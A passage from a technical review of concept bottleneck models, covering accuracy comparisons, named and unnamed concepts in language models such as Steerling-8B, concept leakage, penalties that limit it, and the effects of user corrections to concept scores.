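They also propose a check to run before training. It takes the 100 highest concept scores for each image, turns them into probabilities and measures their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 scores are equal. On the ImageNet subset, entropy averaged 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts and 4.50 for the Roman law concepts. On CUB, it averaged 4.31 for the human attributes and 4.49 for the Roman law concepts, so the check separates the two sets much less clearly for birds.

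### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Since random concepts do well only in large numbers, Srivastava and colleagues limit how many each class may use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the number of non-zero weights in the label layer divided by the number of classes. To reach an NEC of 5, they start with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weights, weaken it until about five per class are non-zero, and delete the smallest weights if there are still too many. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The first three columns use the same CLIP image network, and the last uses a network already trained to recognise CUB's species.

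| Concepts | CIFAR-10, % | ImageNet, % | CUB, % | CUB, bird-trained network, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55 | 18.04 | 25.37 | 68.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 52.88 | 31.35 | 53.51 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 24.27 | 41.97 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 59.74 | 60.38 | 75.79 |

Limiting NEC separates real concepts from random ones when the features come from CLIP. It largely fails with the bird-trained network, where random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. That network's features already separate the species so well that five arbitrary combinations of them are often enough to tell the species apart. A low NEC is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful unless a random list is tested on the same image network.

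The limit also makes short explanations more accurate. Many systems show users only the five concepts that contributed most to an answer. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of Label-free CBM's answers and 81% of LaBo's changed, so many answers had depended on concepts that users would not see. Only 0.12% of answers changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5.

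Another remedy is to shorten the whole list. Yan and colleagues searched GPT-3's attributes for a small, useful set and classified CUB's 200 species with 60.27% accuracy using only 32. But each classification depends on all 32 scores. When Srivastava and colleagues limited this method to five concepts, its accuracy was 3.63%.

Wang and Paschke arrange the concepts in a tree. The model first makes a broad choice, for example between animals and vehicles, and each later decision uses its own short list of concepts. Their ordinary concept bottleneck model had used "vehicle body paint" to identify a cat. The tree prevents this by keeping vehicle concepts off the path to "cat". On CIFAR-10, the tree used about 7 concepts per class and LaBo used 58, with similar accuracy (91.59% and 90.93%). With random concepts, the tree's accuracy was only 76.46%.

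Once a list of concepts is reasonable and short, its source may matter little. Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with phrases mined from image captions, kept everything else the same, and gained less than half a point on CUB at an NEC of 5.

### Accuracies in 2026

Cagliyan and colleagues compiled the figures below from several papers. They include two systems not yet described in this report. PS-CBM lets classes share some of their concepts, and HybridCBM adds learned vectors to a written list of concepts and afterwards translates those vectors into text.

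| System | Image network | CIFAR-100, % | CUB, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | convolutional | 68.80 | 58.60 | 67.50 |
| LaBo | convolutional | 68.10 | 66.80 | 72.10 |
| VLG-CBM | convolutional | 68.30 | 68.00 | 65.70 |
| PS-CBM | convolutional | 72.10 | 70.10 | 74.00 |
| HybridCBM | transformer | 86.22 | 84.25 | 83.67 |
| CBM-Suite | differs by dataset | 92.50 | 86.73 | 81.56 |

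The table can't be used to rank the methods because their backbones (the pretrained image networks under the concept layer) differ. Label-free CBM gets 58.60% on CUB in the table but 74.31% in its own paper, where the backbone had already been trained on CUB. LaBo gets 66.80% in the table and 81.00% with a large transformer. CBM-Suite's CUB result also comes from a backbone fine-tuned on CUB, while its other results use Perception Encoder, a much stronger general-purpose network. Changing only the backbone, from an older network to Perception Encoder, raised CBM-Suite's score on the ImageNet subset from 89.16% to 95.84% when CLIP supplied the concept scores.

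The accuracy gap between a CBM and a linear classifier on the same features without concepts is a more useful measure. In Rao and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, which used the same CLIP transformer for every method, the linear classifier scored 80.2%, Discover-then-name 79.5%, LaBo 78.9% and Label-free CBM 75.4%. On CUB, Wang and Paschke's linear classifier scored 71.68% and their tree 65.68%, so concept-based models still lose more accuracy on fine distinctions between birds.

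Tapli and colleagues narrow the gap by also training the label layer to imitate the linear classifier's outputs. With the older backbone, this raised accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the linear classifier. They caution that the resulting models still need testing for leakage.

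## Named concepts inside language models

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, so a few hundred concepts can give it most of the information it needs. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, on any subject, and its choice depends on grammar and spelling as well as on the concepts a person would list. Developers have therefore added unnamed units alongside the units that represent named concepts. The unnamed units keep the text fluent, but the model can also rely on them instead of the named units.

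### Concept labels for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, began with text classification, where a short list is still enough. Their procedure resembles Label-free CBM:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. This produced 208 to 476 concepts per dataset.
2. Turn every text and every concept into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and use their dot product as the concept's score for that text.
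3. Set the score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's own.
4. Train a pretrained language model with a concept layer on top to reproduce these scores.
5. Train a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept layer's positive activations.

Step 2 took about 1.6 hours for 560,000 texts. Asking a language model about each concept took over eight hours for 1,000 texts.

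| Version | Film reviews, % correct | Yelp reviews, % | News topics, % | Encyclopedia topics, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| With step 3 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned network | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

Step 3 closes nearly the whole gap, but the concept labels then partly encode the class, as VLG-CBM's do. For example, "amazing flavors" is set to zero for every negative review, even one that praises the lobster. Crowdworkers rated how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a rival system with labels for only 1,000 texts. On film reviews the two systems tied at 3.47. One text that strongly activated the unit named "clever and unexpected humor" was a complaint about a film's crude slapstick.

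Users can still learn something about the predictions from the names. When Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" unit, the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about price.

### Adding units without names

For text generation, Sun and colleagues added two parallel layers to Llama 3 8B, one of named concepts and one of unnamed concepts. A final linear layer combines their outputs into a score for every possible token. The named concepts are only each dataset's own classes, such as four news topics. Designers of image models had already added unlabelled concepts because they suspected that a bottleneck that is too small pushes extra information into the named scores, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025).

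If the unnamed units also encode the news topic, the final layer can ignore the named ones. Sun and colleagues counter this with adversarial training. They train a linear classifier to predict the topic from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier assign every topic the same probability, 25% each for four topics. The classifier is only needed during training.

To test steering, they set one named unit to 100 and the others to zero, generated text without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

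| Dataset | Classes | Detects the class, with / without adversarial training, % | Steering succeeds, with / without, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4 / 96.8 | 82 / 57 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.6 / 98.3 | 95 / 69 |
| News topics | 4 | 94.4 / 94.2 | 85 / 52 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 99.2 / 99.3 | 76 / 21 |

The named units detected the class equally well with and without adversarial training, but they influenced the text much less without it. A unit can match its label almost perfectly while the model relies on something else. Adversarial training reduces this problem, but it removes only the information that a linear classifier can find.

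Control reduced fluency somewhat. On Yelp, the generated text had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model (perplexity is higher when another language model predicts the text less well). Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because broken text can reach about 500.

They also built a chatbot with two units that detect harmless and harmful requests and two that control the reply. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and steering worked 91% of the time. One of the control units produces toxic replies, so a developer has to restrict who can set it.

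### Steerling-8B's concepts

Four topics are far too few for a general-purpose model. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, which the company calls "discovered". *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

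*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains how the company made the labels. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. The company grouped these into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, named the rest with a language model and merged near-duplicates. It then trained a smaller model to label the whole training text, which was over a trillion tokens long.

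Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

### From concepts to tokens

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 instead of strictly one token at a time. For each position, the main network computes a vector h. A concept module then rewrites it as

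h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a vector the model has learned for that concept. The unnamed part û has the same form, and the remainder ε is whatever is left, h − k̂ − û. The score of token y is the dot product of h̄ with that token's weights W_y, so it splits exactly:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

A user can see how much the concept "investing and capital markets" added to the score of "stocks". In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

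The split is exact whatever the concepts mean, because the remainder makes h̄ equal to h. Suppose "stocks" scores 5.0, with 1.5 from named concepts, 3.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If the module had detected no named concepts, the remainder would have been 2.0 and the score would still be 5.0. The architecture therefore doesn't force the prediction to go through the concepts, so training has to encourage it.

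*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no remainder. The company later found that leaving out the remainder harmed small models. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, levelled off around 31% instead of 36%.

### Four losses

Pretraining minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens. The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels, which apply to whole passages and not to single tokens. It therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

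1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens, this gives 0.78. If the label marks the concept as present, the loss is 0.24, and the model can express the concept on any of the tokens.

A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts, which shrinks ε. An independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Like Sun and colleagues' classifier, the independence loss addresses only linear relations.

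The company also drops the remainder at random during training. For much of pretraining, it sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones, so that the token loss is less likely to fill the predictions with other information. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, phasing out this replacement early lowered the match between the named vectors and their labels from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5, as rated by a language model. Performance on the language tests didn't change, so the small model evidently did not need well-matched names to predict text.

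### What the module costs

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, the company trained small models with and without it and fitted curves relating compute to loss. It concludes that the module adds a small offset that does not grow with scale. This conclusion is uncertain because the module changed the fitted exponent relating the best model size to compute. The exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.62 for models that predict the next token and fell from 0.63 to 0.50 for diffusion models. The module also made up 89% of the parameters at the smallest size but only about 4% of Steerling-8B, so the small models are weak evidence about the large one.

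The company extrapolated from small models to about 250 times the compute of the largest one and predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly close, but measuring how much the module raises the loss at this size would require an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without it.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its average over seven tests is 51.6%, while the others range from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Without the school mathematics test, on which Steerling-8B scores 44.4% and Llama 2 scores 13.1%, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead.

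### How much of a prediction has a name

In its release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company attributes over 84% of the contribution to each token to the concept module. The later figure in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is 87.6%. Both figures pool named and unnamed concepts:

contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In an invented example where named concepts supply 0.2, unnamed ones 4.0 and the remainder 0.6, the result would be 87.5%, although the named concepts account for only 4%. The published figure is consistent with such a split, and the company doesn't report the named concepts' share separately. A model trained without a remainder would score 100% by definition.

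Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets each unnamed concept by finding the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most, much as Rao and colleagues named image units after training. But these names are interpretations of what the model learned, and no labels constrained the concepts to match them.

### Steering Steerling-8B

The company steers the model towards a named concept by adding that concept's vector to the hidden vectors in several layers of the main network. It tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read.

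| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Final model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The pretrained model expressed the concepts more strongly when steered than when prompted, but its text was worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The company then trained the model to respond to injected vectors, rewarding it for activating the right named unit and for producing words typical of the concept. In a controlled comparison, this training raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, and the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14. Most of the final model's improvement in expressing concepts therefore seems to come from other training after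 pretraining.

When Guide Labs suppressed the concept of academic publishing by subtracting its vector, the scores of words such as "publisher" fell, but those of unrelated words such as "breakpoints" rose. The company now lowers only the scores of words that the suppressed concept promotes. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), it traces harmful text, such as instructions for explosives, to concepts and then suppresses those concepts.

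These tests show that the vectors can change the text, which is useful, but they are weaker evidence that the named units matter in ordinary use. An injected vector changes h, so its effect can reach the output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Suppression also acts partly on the word scores directly.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside test of Steerling-8B, replaced the activations of the model's named concepts with chosen values. It concludes that mechanistic methods, including this one, cannot correct language models' errors. But it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, while only about 8% of the company's library falls under medicine, so the result may be weak evidence about the other concepts.

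### Can training for labels produce only the appearance?

A LessWrong post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that matching activations to labels could make the model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect" on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "the Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model on the signal people use to inspect it. Such training could improve the signal without making it reflect the computation more accurately.

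Sun and colleagues' units had this fault without adversarial training. Steerling-8B has its own safeguards, including the independence loss, so it may not have the same fault.

In reply, Guide Labs cites the contribution figure and reports that removing the remainder from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts together account for most of the prediction, but the unnamed ones could account for nearly all of that. The company also reports that, given one passage with a concept and one without it, the named unit scores the first higher 96.2% of the time. That measures detection, and the company warns in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that detecting information doesn't confirm that a model uses it. Ismail and colleagues add that classifiers find concepts more easily in the named part than in the rest of the representation,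 but the rest could still contain enough for the model to use.

The objection could be settled by removing named contributions while holding the unnamed part and the remainder at their original values. If the software recalculated the remainder, it would restore what the tester had removed. The test would have two parts:

- Remove all the named contributions from ordinary text and measure how much the prediction loss rises. Then do the same for the unnamed contributions.
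- Remove one concept from passages about it and from unrelated passages. As a control, remove an equally large contribution from another named concept.

If the model's predictions depend on the labelled units, the first removal should make them substantially worse, and removing "investing" should mainly harm predictions about investing. Checking that a token's score falls by the amount attributed to the concept would not be enough, because the linear formula guarantees that result.

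A low leakage score can't replace this test. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one image model had almost no measured leakage because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the examples, which would be a useful further control. If a small version of Steerling trained on shuffled labels predicted text equally well and still had a contribution figure near 87%, neither result would be evidence that the names matter.

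## Checking whether a named concept carries only what its name says

Koh and colleagues train each score in a concept layer to predict its concept, and Guide Labs does much the same with Steerling-8B's named units. This training penalises a score for failing to predict its concept, but not for carrying other information as well. This leakage can cause the model to give a wrong answer when a user correctly edits a score.

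### A true correction with a wrong result

Male cardinals and male summer tanagers both have red wings. Suppose a model scores "red wing" at 0.97 for cardinals and 0.91 for tanagers, perhaps because people photograph cardinals from closer up. Both scores round to "present", so a user would take them to mean the same thing. But the label layer can learn to use the gap to tell the two species apart. For example, it could make the cardinal's total exceed the tanager's by 100 × (score − 0.94), which favors cardinal at 0.97 and tanager at 0.91.

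| Photograph | "Red wing" score | Probability of cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 0.97 | 95% |
| Summer tanager | 0.91 | 5% |
| The same tanager, after a user sets the score to 1 | 1.00 | 99.8% |

The user saw a red wing and correctly marked it as fully present. In the label layer, a higher score counts as evidence for a cardinal, so the correction made the model's correct answer wrong. A weight of 100 is extreme, but in a model with 112 scores, small weights on many of them can have the same effect.

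### Why rounding is not enough

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the gap between 0.91 and 0.97, but the scores could still carry other information. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A layer of 112 rounded scores can hold up to 112 bits. A network could recognise the species from the whole photograph and output a fixed pattern of 0s and 1s for it. Rounding therefore can't rule out leakage, but the spare capacity doesn't prove that leakage occurs, because accurate concept labels use it too.

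Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in concept scores not trained for the final task. They trained a network to detect handwritten 4s and 5s using only images of other digits, so the right answer was always "no". A second network, given only those two scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A soft score reflects how close an image comes to counting as a 4, which varies from digit to digit.

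Another test used meaningless concepts, each made by drawing a random boundary through the space of possible images and labelling every image by the side it fell on. With 100 of these concepts, soft scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy. Hard labels, which carry less information, still predicted it with 78% accuracy.

### Measuring the excess

Alshami and colleagues measure the leakage of concept i as

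max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the concept's true value and y the species. H(y) is the average number of bits needed to identify the species, and I(a; b) is the number of bits a provides about b. With equal numbers of cardinals and tanagers, H(y) is 1. The true value of "red wing" provides no information about the species, since both species have red wings, while the score identifies the species completely. The leakage is therefore 1, and rounding the score reduces it to 0.

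*Measuring What Matters* also measures leakage between concepts by comparing how much information two scores share with how much their true values share. These averages can miss leakage that is spread across many scores. If ten scores each carry a little information about the species, the measured leakage for each may be close to zero while the label layer combines them into a confident answer.

Another test compares the model with one that receives the true concept values. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded knee x-rays using a single concept at a time. Given the concept's true value, a model had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A jointly trained model, which predicted the concept from the x-ray, had lower errors, from 0.44 to 0.50. The predicted concept could be more useful than the true value only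 if it carried additional information. When the researchers trained the concept score without using the grade, the errors were mostly close to those with the true values.

Leakage also grows when the list lacks a concept the task depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and named only two of them. A network given the true values of those two got 75% of answers right, but a jointly trained concept bottleneck got over 90%. Adding an unnamed unit didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably represent the missing concept and sometimes represented the named ones.

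### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these failures to the training objective. Ordinary training makes each score contain all the available information about its concept (sufficiency), but doesn't make it contain only that information (minimality). In the worst case, a score could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

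Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty on

I(Z; X | C)

This is the information that the score still provides about the image X once the concept's true value is known. For the two red-winged birds it is above zero, because knowing that the wing is red leaves the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 unexplained. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network, so Almudévar and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. With their choice of normal distributions, the bound reduces to a squared error:

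1. Compute a raw score for each concept, before any conversion to a probability, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Predict the concepts and the final answer from the noisy scores.
3. Give each score a target of +3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent.
4. Minimise label loss + β × (sum of the concept losses) + γ × (sum of the squared distances from the targets).

On the raw scale, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to about 2.3 and 3.5. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise obscures much of any remaining gap. A user's correction sets the score to +3 or −3, the values the label layer was trained on. Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles of past scores for corrections instead.

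Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some attributes from the concept list and calculating how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. A few known factors, such as shape and colour, determine each image in the MPI3D and Shapes3D collections. The table uses the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary CBM, % | Leakage, Minimal CBM, % | Accuracy, ordinary CBM, % | Accuracy, Minimal CBM, % |
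|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

The task in the first two rows was to name an object's shape from concepts that are nearly unrelated to shape. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy therefore indicated leakage, and the drop to about 25–30% is what a bottleneck without leakage should produce. The penalty did much less on photographs. It barely changed leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult when images vary a lot.

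Concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. Correcting many concepts sometimes raised the ordinary model's error. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most when users corrected only some of the concepts.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a related penalty reduced leakage without lowering accuracy, even after the researchers removed many concepts. If the remaining concepts can't determine the answer, removing all leakage should lower accuracy. A penalty that doesn't lower accuracy has probably left some leakage, unless it also reduces overfitting.

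Minimality can't ensure that a score is grounded, meaning that it depends on the evidence a person would look at to judge the concept. Since CUB's usual labels are the same for a whole species, a network could recognise a cardinal by its face and set all 112 scores to the cardinal's targets. The penalty would be zero, but the "red wing" score would not depend on the wing.

### How much CUB's concepts can explain

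Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-wide labels with the crowdworkers' original labels for individual photographs. The two agree on about 82% of all photograph-concept pairs, and on about 84% of those where the worker was certain. Some of the mismatch comes from the majority vote, workers' mistakes, and photographs in which the named part is out of view. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements where the worker was certain, the worker had marked a concept that the species label lacks.

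A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore get about 82% concept accuracy when scored against the species labels, but the concept models in the audit got about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be predicting what is typical of the species, including features the photograph doesn't show. The inference is reasonable, but a model could also exceed 82% by judging photographs correctly where the workers were wrong.

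They then trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels for the same 112 concepts. The best classifier was 37.5% accurate, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. Yan and colleagues' 47.38% came from using all 312 attributes. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label can't record how red a wing is. Even so, the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

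### Around the scores or inside them

The extra accuracy might come from information that bypasses the displayed scores. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a new linear classifier to its concept scores alone. They tested an ordinary jointly trained CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), which displays a score for each concept but classifies with vectors it stores alongside the scores.

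| Model and training labels | Own accuracy, % | From soft scores, % | From rounded scores, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species-wide labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM, species-wide labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM, per-photograph labels | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM, per-photograph labels | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

When the CEM was trained on per-photograph labels, its scores accounted for all but 15 points of its accuracy. A classifier fitted to its vectors recovered 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors, which users don't see. For models trained on species-wide labels, rounding removed almost nothing, as the bit count suggests it might.

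Most of the CBM's accuracy could be recovered from its scores, so Saralajew and colleagues investigated how species information gets into them. They built models that limited how much of a photograph each feature could draw on. In ResNet50, a standard image network, a feature can use most or all of the image, while BagNet computes each feature from one small square patch of a 224-pixel-wide image. They trained these models on concepts alone, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting scores.

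| Area available to each feature | Concepts right, % | Species recoverable from the scores, % |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Limiting the model to 33-pixel patches lowered the recoverable accuracy from 72% to 43%, near the level the workers' labels support. Losing distant context may not account for the whole drop. The share of wrong concepts also more than doubled, from about 5 to 11 per photograph, which by itself would make species harder to tell apart. Saralajew and colleagues also note that changing the image network may alter more than the patch size.

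In the 33-pixel design, adding the species loss to training made the concept scores better at identifying species (recoverable accuracy rose from 43% to 55%) but worse at detecting their own concepts (concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%).

The size of a score can also leak information. A standard concept score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and a measure of how well the two vectors align. In one CBM on CUB, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and photographs with long feature vectors tended to activate many concepts together. Fixing both lengths stopped this, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

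### Testing what a score responds to

A patch-based model lets a researcher trace each score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part that the concept names.

| Part named by the concept | Near the part, species-wide labels, % | Near the part, per-photograph labels, % |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
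| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With species-wide labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head usually reveals the species, and every photograph of a species has the same wing labels, so the model can predict those labels from the head. Labels for individual photographs weakened this shortcut. Small patches restrict how much evidence a feature can combine, but the labels influence which patch the model relies on.

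Occlusion tests work on any image model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names, measured how far the concept's score fell, and compared this with the effect of blurring a random area or an unrelated part. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, 0.36 more than a random blur did. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than with a random blur. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's chosen species in 19% of cases, and a user watching the scores would have seen almost no sign of why.

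The 33-pixel model's result differs by body part. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14. The result looks good when averaged over all concepts, but that average hides the model's use of heads as a proxy.

Earlier work had raised the same doubt. Margeloiu and colleagues produced saliency maps in which the concept for wing pattern covered the whole bird, though such maps are themselves imperfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, set out three tests of whether a score ignores irrelevant parts of an image:

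- Alter everything outside the relevant region in whatever way moves the score most.
- Compare the image with real images that have the same true value for the concept, and find the largest difference in score.
- Mask the relevant region, then mask the region of an unrelated concept, and compare the effects.

The altered images in the first test may be unlike any the model will process in use, and the second test needs a large dataset. Masking is the practical compromise if someone has marked where each concept appears. Raman and colleagues found that many concept models respond to irrelevant regions even when the dataset contains no misleading correlations.

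### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list omits scales, for example, a model that uses each concept only for what its name says won't reliably identify reptiles, and few people will adopt a model that gives up a lot of accuracy to avoid leakage.

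On this account, leakage is benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency, which Almudévar and colleagues use in a different sense, means here that the model keeps all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another loss to training, which measures the error in the final answer when all the named concepts are set to their true values and everything else is left as the model computed it.

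The main test used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 named ones reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM whose label layer had learned only from true concepts. Both detected the named concepts about equally well. Corrections normally have no effect on large hybrid models, but with the added loss this one improved as the simulated user corrected more concepts.

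Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which inputs had the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of its top five with the CBM without unnamed units, and two copies of that CBM with different random starts shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the CBM. This is good evidence that the loss makes the hybrid use the named concepts much as the CBM does. The comparison doesn't show how much of an answer comes from those concepts, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

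### Corrections that stop partway

The added loss covers the case in which a user has corrected every concept, but real users correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, call a set of true corrections harmful if it raises the model's average loss. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

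Correcting a concept score can make a right answer wrong. Suppose one of two species has red wings, and an unnamed unit signals whether to keep or reverse the answer that the "red wing" score suggests. The model wrongly scores a red wing as absent, but the unnamed unit signals "reverse", so the answer is right. If a user corrects the score to "present", the unit still signals "reverse", and the answer becomes wrong. This happens because the label layer learned to use the score and the unit together, including when the score was mistaken, and the correction changed only the score.

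Verghese and colleagues tested hybrid models on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Training with the loss for fully corrected concepts changed the average effect of correcting all the concepts from harmful to slightly helpful. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was still higher at some point during the process than before any correction.

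Their remedy is a penalty on each step that makes things worse:

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

Training samples steps at random, because 50 concepts have 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections. It also blocks this penalty from changing the concept scores, so the model has to adapt its unnamed units and label layer instead. With both losses, the share of orders containing a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the largest rise in loss along an order shrank from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the concept predictions were slightly less accurate than without either loss.

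The remaining harm is small on average, but it may be larger for individual photographs. Like Koh and colleagues' simulated user, this one made no mistakes and picked concepts at random.

### When each side is right

Almudévar and colleagues have the stronger argument wherever a person reads a named score as a measurement or edits it. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to present, the effect should reflect only bone spurs. Leakage is also hard to justify when the list of concepts is nearly complete. In Margeloiu and colleagues' study, using the true values of all ten knee concepts gave a typical error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the jointly trained model, so better concept detection would help more than extra information.

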